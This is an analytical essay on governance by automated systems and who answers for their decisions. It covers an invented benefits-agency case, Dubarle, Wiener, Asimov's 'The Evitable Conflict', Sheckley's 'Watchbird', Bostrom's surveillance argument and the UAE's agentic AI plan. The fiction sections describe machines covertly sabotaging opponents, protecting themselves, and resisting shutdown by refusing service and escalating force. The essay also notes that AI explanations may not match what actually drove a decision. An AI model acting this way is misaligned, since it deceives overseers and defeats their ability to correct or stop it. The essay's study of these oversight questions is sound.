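# Government by machines that monitor citizens and one another, and who answers for it

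## What machine-mediated government is

Machine-mediated government is government in which automated systems prepare, make or carry out public decisions and also do much of the monitoring. Software may calculate a pension, pick out a tax return for audit or block a payment, and other software may check its work. Some of this is everyday practice in most developed countries, some has only been announced by governments, and some exists only in fiction and political theory. Two questions recur in discussions of the subject: who remains answerable when many people and machines share oversight, and whether a citizen can successfully challenge a decision nobody can fully explain.

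A machine can have three functions in government. It can administer, which means applying rules to individual cases, for example to grant a licence, set a tax bill or refuse a benefit. It can monitor citizens by collecting and analysing information about them to find those who have broken a rule or seem likely to. And it can monitor other machines by inspecting what other software has done and reporting or blocking whatever breaks a rule. Mistakes come to light differently in each case. A person who wrongly loses a benefit usually notices. If a fraud system wrongly flags someone, that person may learn of it only when an investigator calls. When a machine that checks other machines misses an error, nobody may notice, because a missed error looks the same from outside as a clean result.

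The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) gives a rough measure of how far governments have gone. It draws on a survey of 36 OECD members, which are mostly wealthy democracies (Germany and the United States did not take part). Of these, 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Most used it for internal paperwork (31 countries) and public services (27), but only 12 had used it to strengthen oversight and accountability. The survey includes any use, so a chatbot counts as much as a system that can stop someone's income. One of the report's examples of oversight is Alice, a Brazilian system that continuously analyses public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 Alice analysed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, covering contracts worth about 4.15 billion euros. Alice monitors the spending of public bodies, though, not the conduct of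 other software.

An invented case shows all three functions working together. A tenant applies to a national benefits agency to renew her housing benefit. The agency runs three AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through other software, with limited human direction. The assessor compares her application with tax and rent records and finds her eligible. The fraud scorer compares her file with past cases of fraud and gives it a high risk score. The auditor checks the other two agents' records, finds that both followed their instructions and lets the result stand. Her payment stops the next morning. No official has read her file, although a duty manager could have halted any of the agents from his screen.

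### Algocracy, bureaucracy and digital services

Academics usually call this kind of rule algocracy, a term that comes from the study of office work. In 1999 and 2000 the sociologist A. Aneesh interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the United States and India to learn how American companies directed work done on another continent. P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies* reprints long excerpts from the resulting paper. In the paper, Aneesh distinguishes bureaucracy, or rule by office, from rule by surveillance, where people behave because someone may be watching, and from algocracy, or rule by code. His example of algocracy is a bank teller filling in a form on a computer. The teller cannot enter an address in the phone number field because the form doesn't accept it, so no one has to give an order or threaten punishment.

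Aneesh concluded from this that authority in code needs no legitimacy in the sense used by Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied why people accept being ruled. He argued that people see no alternative against which to judge such authority. His argument is more convincing for a form than for a government, because the tenant can compare her treatment with many things, starting with the statute that entitles her to the money.

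Aneesh's later article, *Global Labor* (2009), contrasts algocracy with bureaucracy and the market. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies that contrast to public decisions. Prices structure and constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Danaher uses the term for a system in which algorithms collect, organise and help to share the data that decisions are based on, and so shape how people inside the system deal with one another, with the data and with the public. The categories overlap. In the tenant's case, a statute sets the entitlement, officials hold their posts under civil service rules, and software determines which files any official sees.

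Danaher does not use "algocracy" to mean that computers have seized power and govern in their own interest. He also does not intend the word as an insult, although he goes on to argue that algocracy threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Aneesh's definition is wide enough to take in almost any online form, so something further has to separate machine-mediated government from an ordinary digital service. A website where people pay a parking fine leaves the decision to fine them where it was. The line falls where the output of software settles, or heavily steers, what happens to a person. Quite simple software can cross it, as a classification by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, makes clear. They distinguish five types:

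- Hand-coded systems apply rules that people wrote, as Florida's ACCESS platform does for welfare eligibility.
- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect.
- Black-box systems have learned rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect.
- General-purpose systems start from a model that an outside company trained for many uses. New York City's MyCity chatbot was one, and it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
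- Agentic systems act on their own initiative over a series of steps.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the last type often has no single moment of decision to examine afterwards, so oversight has to follow the process while it runs. Their public-sector example is still largely a plan. Estonia is adding a language model to its chatbot Bürokratt so that it can query state databases, and hopes the chatbot will one day coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

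*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents as systems able to take complex, goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. It treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which depends on a system's autonomy, its effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. On that view, a fraud scorer that only prints a number is hardly an agent, but it becomes more of one as the benefits agency lets it request bank records, open an investigation and suspend a payment. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and keep working over longer periods. That term fits the benefits agency's three agents together better than it fits any of them alone.

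### Humans in, on and out of the loop

The standard terms for the human role in such systems come from the debate about armed drones. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets by itself, while someone watches and can override it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can override it. Danaher applies these terms to tax enforcement, where algorithms might pick people to audit only when an official asks, issue summonses automatically under supervision, or do everything alone.

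*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives a sharper test. A human is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision can be made without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, as a switch, if the system makes decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. An official whose signature is required is therefore a gate, even if they sign carelessly. An official who has an hour to object is a switch, and so is the duty manager in the benefits agency. An agency can move its staff from one position to the other by changing a single setting, and their screens might look much the same.

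Danaher describes his example of automatic summonses as an on-the-loop system, but adds that human agents would choose whether to carry them out. If a summons has no effect until an official acts on it, the official is a gate by this test, and the example belongs in a different category.

Supervisors also differ in when they act. Baum and Laux separate those who can step in before a decision takes effect from those who read the logs every week and those who set limits in advance and revise them later. Only the first group can save a particular claimant's payment, since the others can only improve how the system treats later cases. Limits fixed in advance may be the only oversight that keeps pace with fast-moving agents.

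Neither position guarantees that the human has any effect. Baum and Laux say that oversight also requires information, ability and authority. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Humanwashing*. They argue that "human in the loop" does not properly describe the decision systems that dominate today, and that people use the phrase mainly to make those systems look safe, much as companies use "green" language about pollution.

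### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice this has three stages: the actor supplies information, the forum debates it with the actor, and the forum judges. This definition can be checked against the facts, and it is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about a government.

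Consequences need only be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined career. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but Bovens counts them as forums because they can be very effective in getting people redress. Parliaments, voters, courts, auditors and professional tribunals are also forums, each with its own standards, so a public body can satisfy one and fail another.

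Accountability once meant that subjects answered to their ruler. Bovens traces the word to 1085, when William I of England made property holders render a count of what they owned. Much later, it came to mean that rulers answer to the people they rule. A state that monitors its citizens is still doing what William did. That may be justified, but it does not make the state accountable to anyone.

Several neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from this one:

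**Transparency** means that information is open to view. It helps a forum, but nobody has to read what an agency publishes, ask about it or judge it.

**Responsibility** here means that a person had the knowledge and control needed to be fairly blamed. It can exist without accountability, and the reverse is also true. A minister may have to answer to parliament for an error she knew nothing about, while a badly careless programmer may never appear before any forum. For some harms, there may be nobody who meets the test for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Bovens notes that French, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of the English "accountability", which makes the two concepts easy to confuse.

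**Liability** is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The law can place it on a whole organisation, so that a court does not have to find out which official did what.

**Control** is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and vetoes, which do not require anyone to justify anything. The machine auditor in the benefits agency can inspect the machine assessor's records and could have blocked the result, so it exercises control. But the assessor does not owe the auditor a justification in any ordinary sense, and it is hard to say what would count as a consequence for the assessor. Adding monitors can therefore increase control over a system without making anybody more accountable for it.

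### Opacity, contestability and legitimacy

A forum that wants an explanation may be blocked by secrecy, when somebody withholds the grounds of a decision, or by opacity, when people cannot understand those grounds even if nobody is hiding them. Danaher similarly separates worries about covert data collection, which are fundamentally about privacy, from worries about systems beyond human comprehension, which are about political authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, counts both trade secrets and complexity as opacity, because either way the people affected get no reasons. But there is good reason to keep separate words, because the remedies differ. A court can order a company to hand over its fraud model, but no court order will make the model easy to understand.

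Disclosure therefore does not guarantee understanding. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a regulator may be unable to understand a technically transparent system in their charge. Opacity is not unique to machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that thousands of interacting hand-written rules can also be more than a person can hold in mind. Language models can also mislead people by producing a fluent explanation that does not reflect the actual basis of the decision.

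Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it before someone independent and have it changed. An explanation can help but is neither enough nor always necessary. The tenant might get a clear letter and find that she has nowhere to appeal. Or she might never learn what drove her risk score and still win by producing receipts that prove the rent record was wrong. Abiri calls for accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress, and accepts published principles and a reliable second look as substitutes when nobody can explain an individual output.

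Governments have so far found it easier to publish information about their AI systems than to provide redress. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study which concluded that Canada's federal AI register makes AI systems visible but doesn't give people a way to contest them. In the OECD survey, 11 of 36 countries audited AI systems after deployment, and only 8 had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. People in the other 28 can still use ordinary appeals and courts, but few governments seem to have created a route designed for automated decisions.

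Legitimacy has two meanings. Danaher uses the word for the property that public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Abiri, following a sociological tradition, uses it for the widespread belief that power is rightful. People may accept a system that has no right to rule or distrust one that is properly authorised, so evidence of public acceptance cannot by itself show whether an authority is legitimate in Danaher's sense. From here on, "legitimacy" has Danaher's meaning, and Abiri's is called "belief in legitimacy".

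### Who could be called to answer

Suppose the tenant appeals and a tribunal restores her payment. The decision was contestable, but nobody has yet answered for it, and a parliamentary committee decides to find out who should.

Traditionally, the minister would answer for the decision. She can appear before the committee, apologise and resign, but she knows no more about the fraud score than its members do. The agency could answer as a body, and a court could make it pay compensation, though from public money. The duty manager had the power to halt the agents, but his screen showed that the auditor had found nothing wrong. The companies that built the agents may understand them best, but under their contracts they may have to explain them only to the agency. The agents left complete logs and could generate a justification on request, but the committee could not know whether it was the true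 one and would have no obvious penalty to threaten them with. Bovens's definition requires someone who must explain the decision, can be questioned about it and may face consequences. It is not clear which of these candidates, if any, meets it.

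## How government by machines has been imagined since 1948

The idea of a machine that governs is almost as old as the electronic computer. Writers who imagined such a machine had to decide whom it would watch, who would check it and who would answer for its mistakes. In stories and thought experiments, they could work out the consequences of a single assumption, such as a machine that never errs, although these works cannot show how a real system will behave.

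### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published an article about a future "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Its author, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican theologian with a strong interest in logic, was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first articles in the general press on the new calculating machines, and points out that hardly any true computers existed then. *Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the French text.

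Dubarle started from two devices. Anti-aircraft gunners already used a machine that estimated where a plane would probably be, given its type, its recent course and the fact that the pilot knew he was under fire. He thought engineers could also build a machine that played chess better than an average player. The first showed that a machine could predict what people would do, and the second that it could pick the most favourable decision, at least within limits. A governing machine would do both. It would collect information, for instance on production and markets, and calculate how a situation would most probably develop, given people's average psychology and the measures the government could take at that moment. Dubarle then imagined an apparatus that covered every political decision, either in many separate states or under a single world government.

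He expected such a machine to favour the state because he saw government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. He meant a game in the sense used by the mathematician John von Neumann, who analysed situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the separate decisions. Just by playing well, and without needing violence, it could leave any other player with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

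Suppose a group of farmers hold back their grain to get a higher price. The state's machine predicts how much they will hold back and for how long, and the state releases its own grain reserves the week the farmers' loans fall due. The price drops, the farmers who waited go bankrupt, and the next year everyone else sells on schedule. No official has given an order or broken a law, so a farmer who went to court could complain only that the government had correctly predicted what the farmers would do.

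Dubarle did not expect this soon. The volume of information was one obstacle, but the instability of the predictions worried him more. People change how they play when they see the results, so the rules of the game shift while the machine is calculating. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He could find only two conditions that would keep the predictions stable. Either most players would be too unaware of what was happening to react, in which case better-informed players could exploit them and might even try to keep them unaware, or the players would be willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

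Dubarle feared a vast world state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible basis for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He thought anyone who saw it clearly would find it worse than hell. Such a state could arise because a government whose machine predicts badly can either improve the machine or make the population easier to predict.

Dubarle did not assign anyone to check the machine. In his article, citizens are players whom the state outmanoeuvres, and it does not have to give them reasons. His only suggested precaution was for cybernetics teams to recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. His alarm faded quickly. Triclot quotes a September 1950 article in which Dubarle wrote that the means for scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

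### Wiener's reply

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener quoted much of Dubarle's article in English and replied to it. The translation is loose at an important point. Dubarle's machine compares policies by taking into account the measures a government could adopt, but the machine in Wiener's version mostly forecasts, because it takes into account the quantities somebody could measure.

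Wiener feared that a person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He was not afraid that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because he thought it far too crude, with less than a thousandth of a human being's capacity for independent, purposeful behaviour. He also saw a danger that political leaders might govern without machines, through techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He believed that something like this already existed on both sides of the Cold War, where machine-like groups of men made policy by applying the theory of games.

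This only half answers Dubarle. Wiener rejects the fear that the machine itself would rule, which Dubarle had not expressed. In Dubarle's article the state is the player and the machine serves it. Wiener then restates, more bluntly, the fear Dubarle did express, that informed players would exploit an unaware public. The two men agree about the machine's main weakness. Wiener wrote that it could not yet take account of the vast range of human behaviour, so his reassurance was temporary. He also wrote that it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had almost disappeared, and Dubarle's two conditions describe how a government might bring a society closer to that point.

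The reply leaves out the case in which nobody means any harm. The minister who ruins the farmers may sincerely want cheap bread. Her advantage over them comes from knowing and coordinating more than they can, whatever her motives. Wiener wanted people to think harder about what they use machines for, which would help against a careless or selfish ruler but would do little for the farmers, who need some limit on her advantage.

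Wiener is more useful than Dubarle on blame. He argued that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, even when the result is a disaster, and that one that can learn may not decide as its owners would have. In either case, people who hand a decision to the machine remain responsible for it. He applied the same rule to government bureaus, armies and corporations, in which people serve as cogs. That makes the rule fairer but harder to use. In the case of the tenant whose housing benefit stopped, the minister, the duty manager and the software companies each handed over part of the decision. Wiener's rule makes all of them responsible but does not settle what each is responsible for.

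By 1980 the subject was no longer speculative in France. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the college that trains the country's senior civil servants, wrote in *Le Monde* that the average French person appeared in 200 files. He warned that computers could deduce things about people that they had never disclosed or even suspected. He also objected to treating computers as infallible, since they break down and age like other machines and people always choose the questions. He thought officials who hid behind a machine were giving up their freedom. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint his article beside Dubarle's.

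### Asimov's Machines

Dubarle and Wiener both imagined people using a machine for selfish ends. Nobody does so in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In 2052 four Machines, one for each region of the world, plan an economy that supports 3.3 billion people. They work out where factories should go, how much labour a canal will need and which foods people will want next year. As robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids harming a human being. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Officials follow the Machines because they think it wise to, and one regional leader admits that his job is largely a sinecure.

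Then small problems appear, such as World Steel producing 20,000 tons too much and a canal in Mexico falling two months behind. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, investigates and learns that nobody can check the Machines. Engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one, and repeated this through ten steps, until no human could follow the result. The Machines can't check one another independently either, because each treats the output of the other three as correct. When Byerley gives a Machine the steel figures and asks it to account for the discrepancy, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation."

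Byerley suspects sabotage. Several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who dislike the Machines, and he plans to outlaw it and remove its members from responsible posts. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that the Machines are causing the small disturbances themselves, to move their opponents out of positions of influence. She thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from single human beings to humanity as a whole, and that they protect themselves first because losing them would do humanity more economic harm than anything else.

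Disobeying a Machine is no defence against it, because it uses every act of disobedience as data and can adjust its recommendations to match. Suppose a steel director always produces 10 per cent more than his Machine recommends. If the target is 100,000 tons, the Machine can recommend 91,000, and he will produce 100,100.

Asimov's Machines solve the problem that made Dubarle doubt his own prediction by building people's reactions into their forecasts. Both of Dubarle's conditions for stability hold at once, since the public is willing to leave the decisions to the Machines and is unaware of the one fact that might make it resist. The threat of ruin has also become mild. A factory owner who belongs to the Society loses his plant to a more efficient competitor and takes a lesser job there.

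Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, fares worse and is the only person in the affair to be blamed. After a cave-in, officials run his data through the Machine again and get a different answer from the one he used. He protests that he faithfully followed the figures it first gave him. The regional leader laughs this off as an excuse, and Villafranca resigns rather than accept a junior post. If Calvin is right, Villafranca may well have been telling the truth. The only evidence against him comes from the system he accuses, and no independent person kept a record of what it had told him.

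Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. Nothing could disprove it, since each setback for an opponent supports it and an ordinary malfunction would produce the same setbacks. When Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of the climate, economic forces and war. The comparison is weak, because nobody can demand reasons from the weather, whereas people built the Machines, decided to follow them, and could have insisted on keeping a system they could question.

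### Sheckley's watchbirds

In Sheckley's story *Watchbird* (*Galaxy*, February 1953), the machines have a much narrower job. They watch everybody but enforce only the law against murder. Watchbirds are flying devices that detect the brain waves and glandular changes of a person about to commit murder and knock that person down with an electric shock. The American government orders them for every town and gives each of seven manufacturers a regional monopoly.

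Watchbirds that look only for physical signs would stop an estimated 70 per cent of murders, because some murderers show none. To stop the rest, the engineers add circuits that let the birds learn new ways of recognising murder and share them instantly across the network. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, worries that no one is monitoring the birds, but his chief engineer tells him they are no more dangerous than a thermometer.

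At first the birds work very well, and violent crime falls by half and then by half again. But they learn from a definition of murder as an act of violence by which one living organism stops another from functioning, and nobody has told them what counts as an organism. They shock a slaughterhouse worker and block an execution. Then they extend their protection to horses, deer, fish and flies. One drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. Each new definition also adds "murders" to their records, so the birds conclude that mild shocks have failed and start shocking to kill. Famine follows when farmers can no longer plough or harvest, but the birds ignore starvation because it involves no act of violence.

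Wiener had described this kind of failure when discussing chess machines. He distinguished preferences, which a machine may learn to abandon, from constraints, which its builders fix permanently. If the rules of chess are only preferences, a learning machine may switch without notice from playing chess to doing something else entirely. Sheckley's engineers fixed the watchbirds' purpose but let the birds redefine the words it was stated in. When the chief engineer says afterwards that they should have told the birds which acts only look like murder, Gelsen replies that they would first have needed to know exactly what murder is.

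A manufacturer can switch off a watchbird only when it comes in for its weekly service. One company turns off about a quarter of its birds. The rest conclude that they are functioning organisms and that switching them off is murder, so they stop coming in. The government then approves the Hawks, armoured machines that learn even faster and hunt watchbirds. Gelsen proposes waiting six months to a year for the birds to wear out, but the government representative refuses because people are already dying. The Hawks have no restricting circuits either. In the last lines a Hawk discovers that there are other living things to kill, which suggests that every monitor needs another to control it.

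Most of the people involved try to pass the blame on. The manufacturers, who had been proud to be saving the world, say it was a government project and the government must accept both the moral and the financial responsibility. The official in charge says they need not discuss this now. A fisherman whose family is starving can complain only to the company, which cannot help him. Gelsen tells his engineer that he does not hold him responsible: "It's me. It's everyone." That is generous, but blaming everyone would leave the fisherman with nobody to compensate him.

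### Bostrom's argument for constant surveillance

Sheckley's officials wanted to stop every murder before it happened. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers the same ambition for acts of mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

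He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have very varied motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade.

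The case for surveillance then runs as follows:

1. Some future invention may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves, so the threat of punishment will not stop them. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which in a world of eight billion is over 8,000 people.
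3. Censorship will not work for long, because others will rediscover the idea, and governments cannot remove materials that the whole economy uses.
4. The remaining option is to catch such people while they are preparing, and for that a state must be able to watch everyone.

Bostrom illustrates the last step with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches the video. The officer can question the wearer, send a drone or the police, and in some cases have the person arrested. He calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

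The officer sees only what the software has selected, so the software alone decides that everybody else is harmless. The officer does seem to have a say in arrests, since the software sends nobody to make them. Other software and other people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom does not describe a body that would hear wearers' complaints, or say who would answer for a wrongful arrest or a missed attack.

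He sets out many of the objections himself. Such a system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. People who know that everything they do is recorded may become timid and conventional. Even a system left switched off creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch it on. He replies that a state could not build the system in the few days between the appearance of a dangerous invention and its first use, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic. He suggests that several independent parties should have to consent before the system can operate. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and says only that his hypothesis adds a reason in favour.

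The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That lowers the risk but does not remove it, since a handful of such people would be enough if they had a powerful enough weapon. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* raises the deeper objection that totalitarian rule helps to create the dangerous minority, which Bostrom treats as more or less given, so surveillance could produce some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and try to identify the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", before anyone invents them. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, which makes the mechanism easy to imagine but does not show how common it is.

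The watchbirds also help to explain a problem with detection. To stop nearly every attack, including those that use new methods, the software must treat a very wide range of behaviour as suspicious. Bostrom says a frightened state might lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He also expects that, after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. He is predicting public opinion, not recommending a policy, but with so many innocent people in prison, much would depend on a prisoner's chance of proving the machine wrong.

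### Errors, motives and the off switch

All these accounts treat error as a large-scale problem. In Dubarle's article the forecasts drift because the public reacts to them. Asimov's Machines make no mistakes, so every apparent mistake must be a policy. The watchbirds carry out a bad definition exactly, and the network copies each new interpretation of it to every bird in the country. Bostrom bases his estimate of the benefits on a system that works as intended. None of them deals much with the kind of error that stopped the tenant's housing benefit, where one record is wrong, one household suffers and the system as a whole appears to be working, so a government can overlook the error for years.

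The accounts differ much more about motives. Wiener worried about people who want power, and Bostrom mainly about private individuals who want to cause destruction. The watchbirds have no motives. Asimov's case is the most instructive, because his Machines have perfect goodwill and Villafranca still cannot get a hearing. People need a forum where they can be heard, even if the machine and those who run it mean well. Asimov could write the goodwill into the story, but a real government would have to find a way to check it.

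Fiction tends to show machines resisting being switched off, and recent scenarios about very capable AI in government often do the same. The watchbirds fight back, and Asimov's Machines remove their opponents before those opponents are strong enough to act. A more ordinary obstacle is that people come to depend on the system. Byerley notes that the Machines have no means of enforcing obedience, and one of his regional leaders insists that his people could manage without them, if more slowly, but nobody in the story tries it. In the benefits agency, the duty manager can halt all three agents, but if the agency has let go the staff who used to read the files, doing so will also stop everyone's rent payments. In these stories, only a police captain in *Watchbird* plans for this. He keeps a skeleton crew in the homicide department when the birds take over its work, and he later needs all of them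 back.

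## Giving public powers to AI agents: the United Arab Emirates and Albania

Two governments have promised to let AI use powers that normally belong to officials. In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania presented a computer-generated character named Diella as a member of his cabinet. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set out to move half of its federal government's work to AI agents within two years. Neither government has yet done quite what it announced. Judging how far each has gone requires a more exact definition of handing over a public power.

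### Task, authority and the duty to answer

A public power is delegated when the person or body that holds it by law lets someone else use it. Suppose a statute lets the minister for benefits stop a tenant's payments. She cannot read every file, so officials decide in her name. Three things might pass from her to them, not necessarily together. The task is the work itself, such as collecting the facts and applying the rule. The legal authority is the capacity to make the result binding, so that an official's decision lawfully stops the payment. The duty to answer is accountability for the decision, in Bovens's sense.

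A minister can easily hand a task to a human official, because she only has to give an order. Giving the official authority usually requires a legal basis, and a court may set aside a decision made without one. Delegation also tends to increase the number of people who must answer for the task, since the official now answers to her superiors while the minister still answers to parliament.

AI agents disrupt this arrangement. An agency can give an agent a task by connecting it to a database. That connection doesn't confer legal authority, but an official who approves whatever appears on her screen in effect lets the agent use her authority, even though it formally remains hers. The duty to answer cannot pass to the agent along with the task, because no court or other forum has an obvious way to penalise an agent. People may therefore have to account for work they had little part in.

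### The Emirati plan

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Emirati prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the plan on 23 April 2026. The official text, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM, describes the aim as moving 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The sheikh added that AI models could already carry out a series of actions without human intervention and would become the government's "executive partner". Taken literally, the plan would give AI agents authority as well as tasks.

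He also said that for two years he would judge his ministers on how well and how fast they adopt the new systems, and on their own mastery of AI. In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its own minister or head to carry out the change, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). This helps accountability because each ministry has a named person in charge. But the same person gets credit for speed, and the prime minister's listed criteria did not include the number of wrong decisions.

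The wording has since become more cautious. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that when the Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, the target was to move half of government operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". A service in which an agent drafts a letter and an official decides whether to send it would meet that target, but not the one set in April.

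Neither announcement specified how the 50% would be measured. It could be a share of services, transactions or hours of work, and a ministry could reach 50% on one measure while making little progress on another. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, said the target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, particularly simple ones that many people use. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

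### What already runs

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May 2026, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) suggests in its title that they took over whole services. The description in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, is more modest:

- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state.
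- The tax auditing agent helps to verify and review data.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for staff who deal with the public.
- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

Only the last seems to manage anything by itself, and it manages computers. The other three do part of an official's task and leave a person between the software and the citizen. The tax agent could still matter a great deal to a shopkeeper if auditors come to trust whatever discrepancies it reports, but only the auditor would have the authority to demand money.

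The Cabinet AI Advisor, unveiled in September, consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse draft policies and laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The government also wants it to monitor continuously how officials carry out the Cabinet's decisions. Ministers keep the authority to decide. But if ministers adopt a bad recommendation, it could affect everyone to whom the resulting rule applies, and none of them would have an individual decision by the software to appeal against.

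Much of the rest is preparation. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report based on WAM's coverage, describes a council meeting in September at which ministers reviewed the project's first phase. That phase consisted of training, evaluating government services and choosing priorities. Some projects ministries had proposed would start operating in the next phase.

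The Cabinet approved FedAI, the platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents, only on 25 November. It gives them a single gateway to commercial and open-source models on state-controlled infrastructure. Two days later the government named its first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The strategy behind the platform aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%. The 90% target will be hard to check unless officials first publish the government's current error rate.

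The part most people will notice is Mira, an agent that will let them ask for government services in their own words. It opens to the public in March 2027, and every federal body must connect its services to it. In early December 2026, almost a third of the way through the two years, the Emirates have some working assistants, but much of the autonomy is still only planned.

### The limit on livelihoods

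On a World Economic Forum panel in Dubai in October 2026, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explained how the government chooses which services to automate. Officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% allowed some tolerance for AI, Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reported. The government was not considering the other 30% for now because the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept. Low-risk services include renewing certain documents. Al Olama called agent decisions that would affect a person's livelihood a "red line."

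He said this mapping was the reason for choosing 50% as the target. But officials evaluated the services in the project's first phase, and ministers reviewed the results of that phase five months after the prime minister announced the figure. Officials may have made an earlier map. If they had not, they already knew how many services had to pass when they sorted them by risk.

The livelihood limit is the most protective part of the plan, but its exact boundary is unclear. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) lists issuing and renewing work permits among Mira's first uses. Foreigners make up most of the country's population, and a foreign worker who loses a permit can lose both a job and the right to stay. Mira could stay within the limit by collecting documents, approving straightforward renewals and passing every possible refusal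 to an official. If it could refuse a renewal itself, it would breach the limit from the start. Even under the cautious design, a worker whose file waits three weeks for an official may lose the job before the approval comes.

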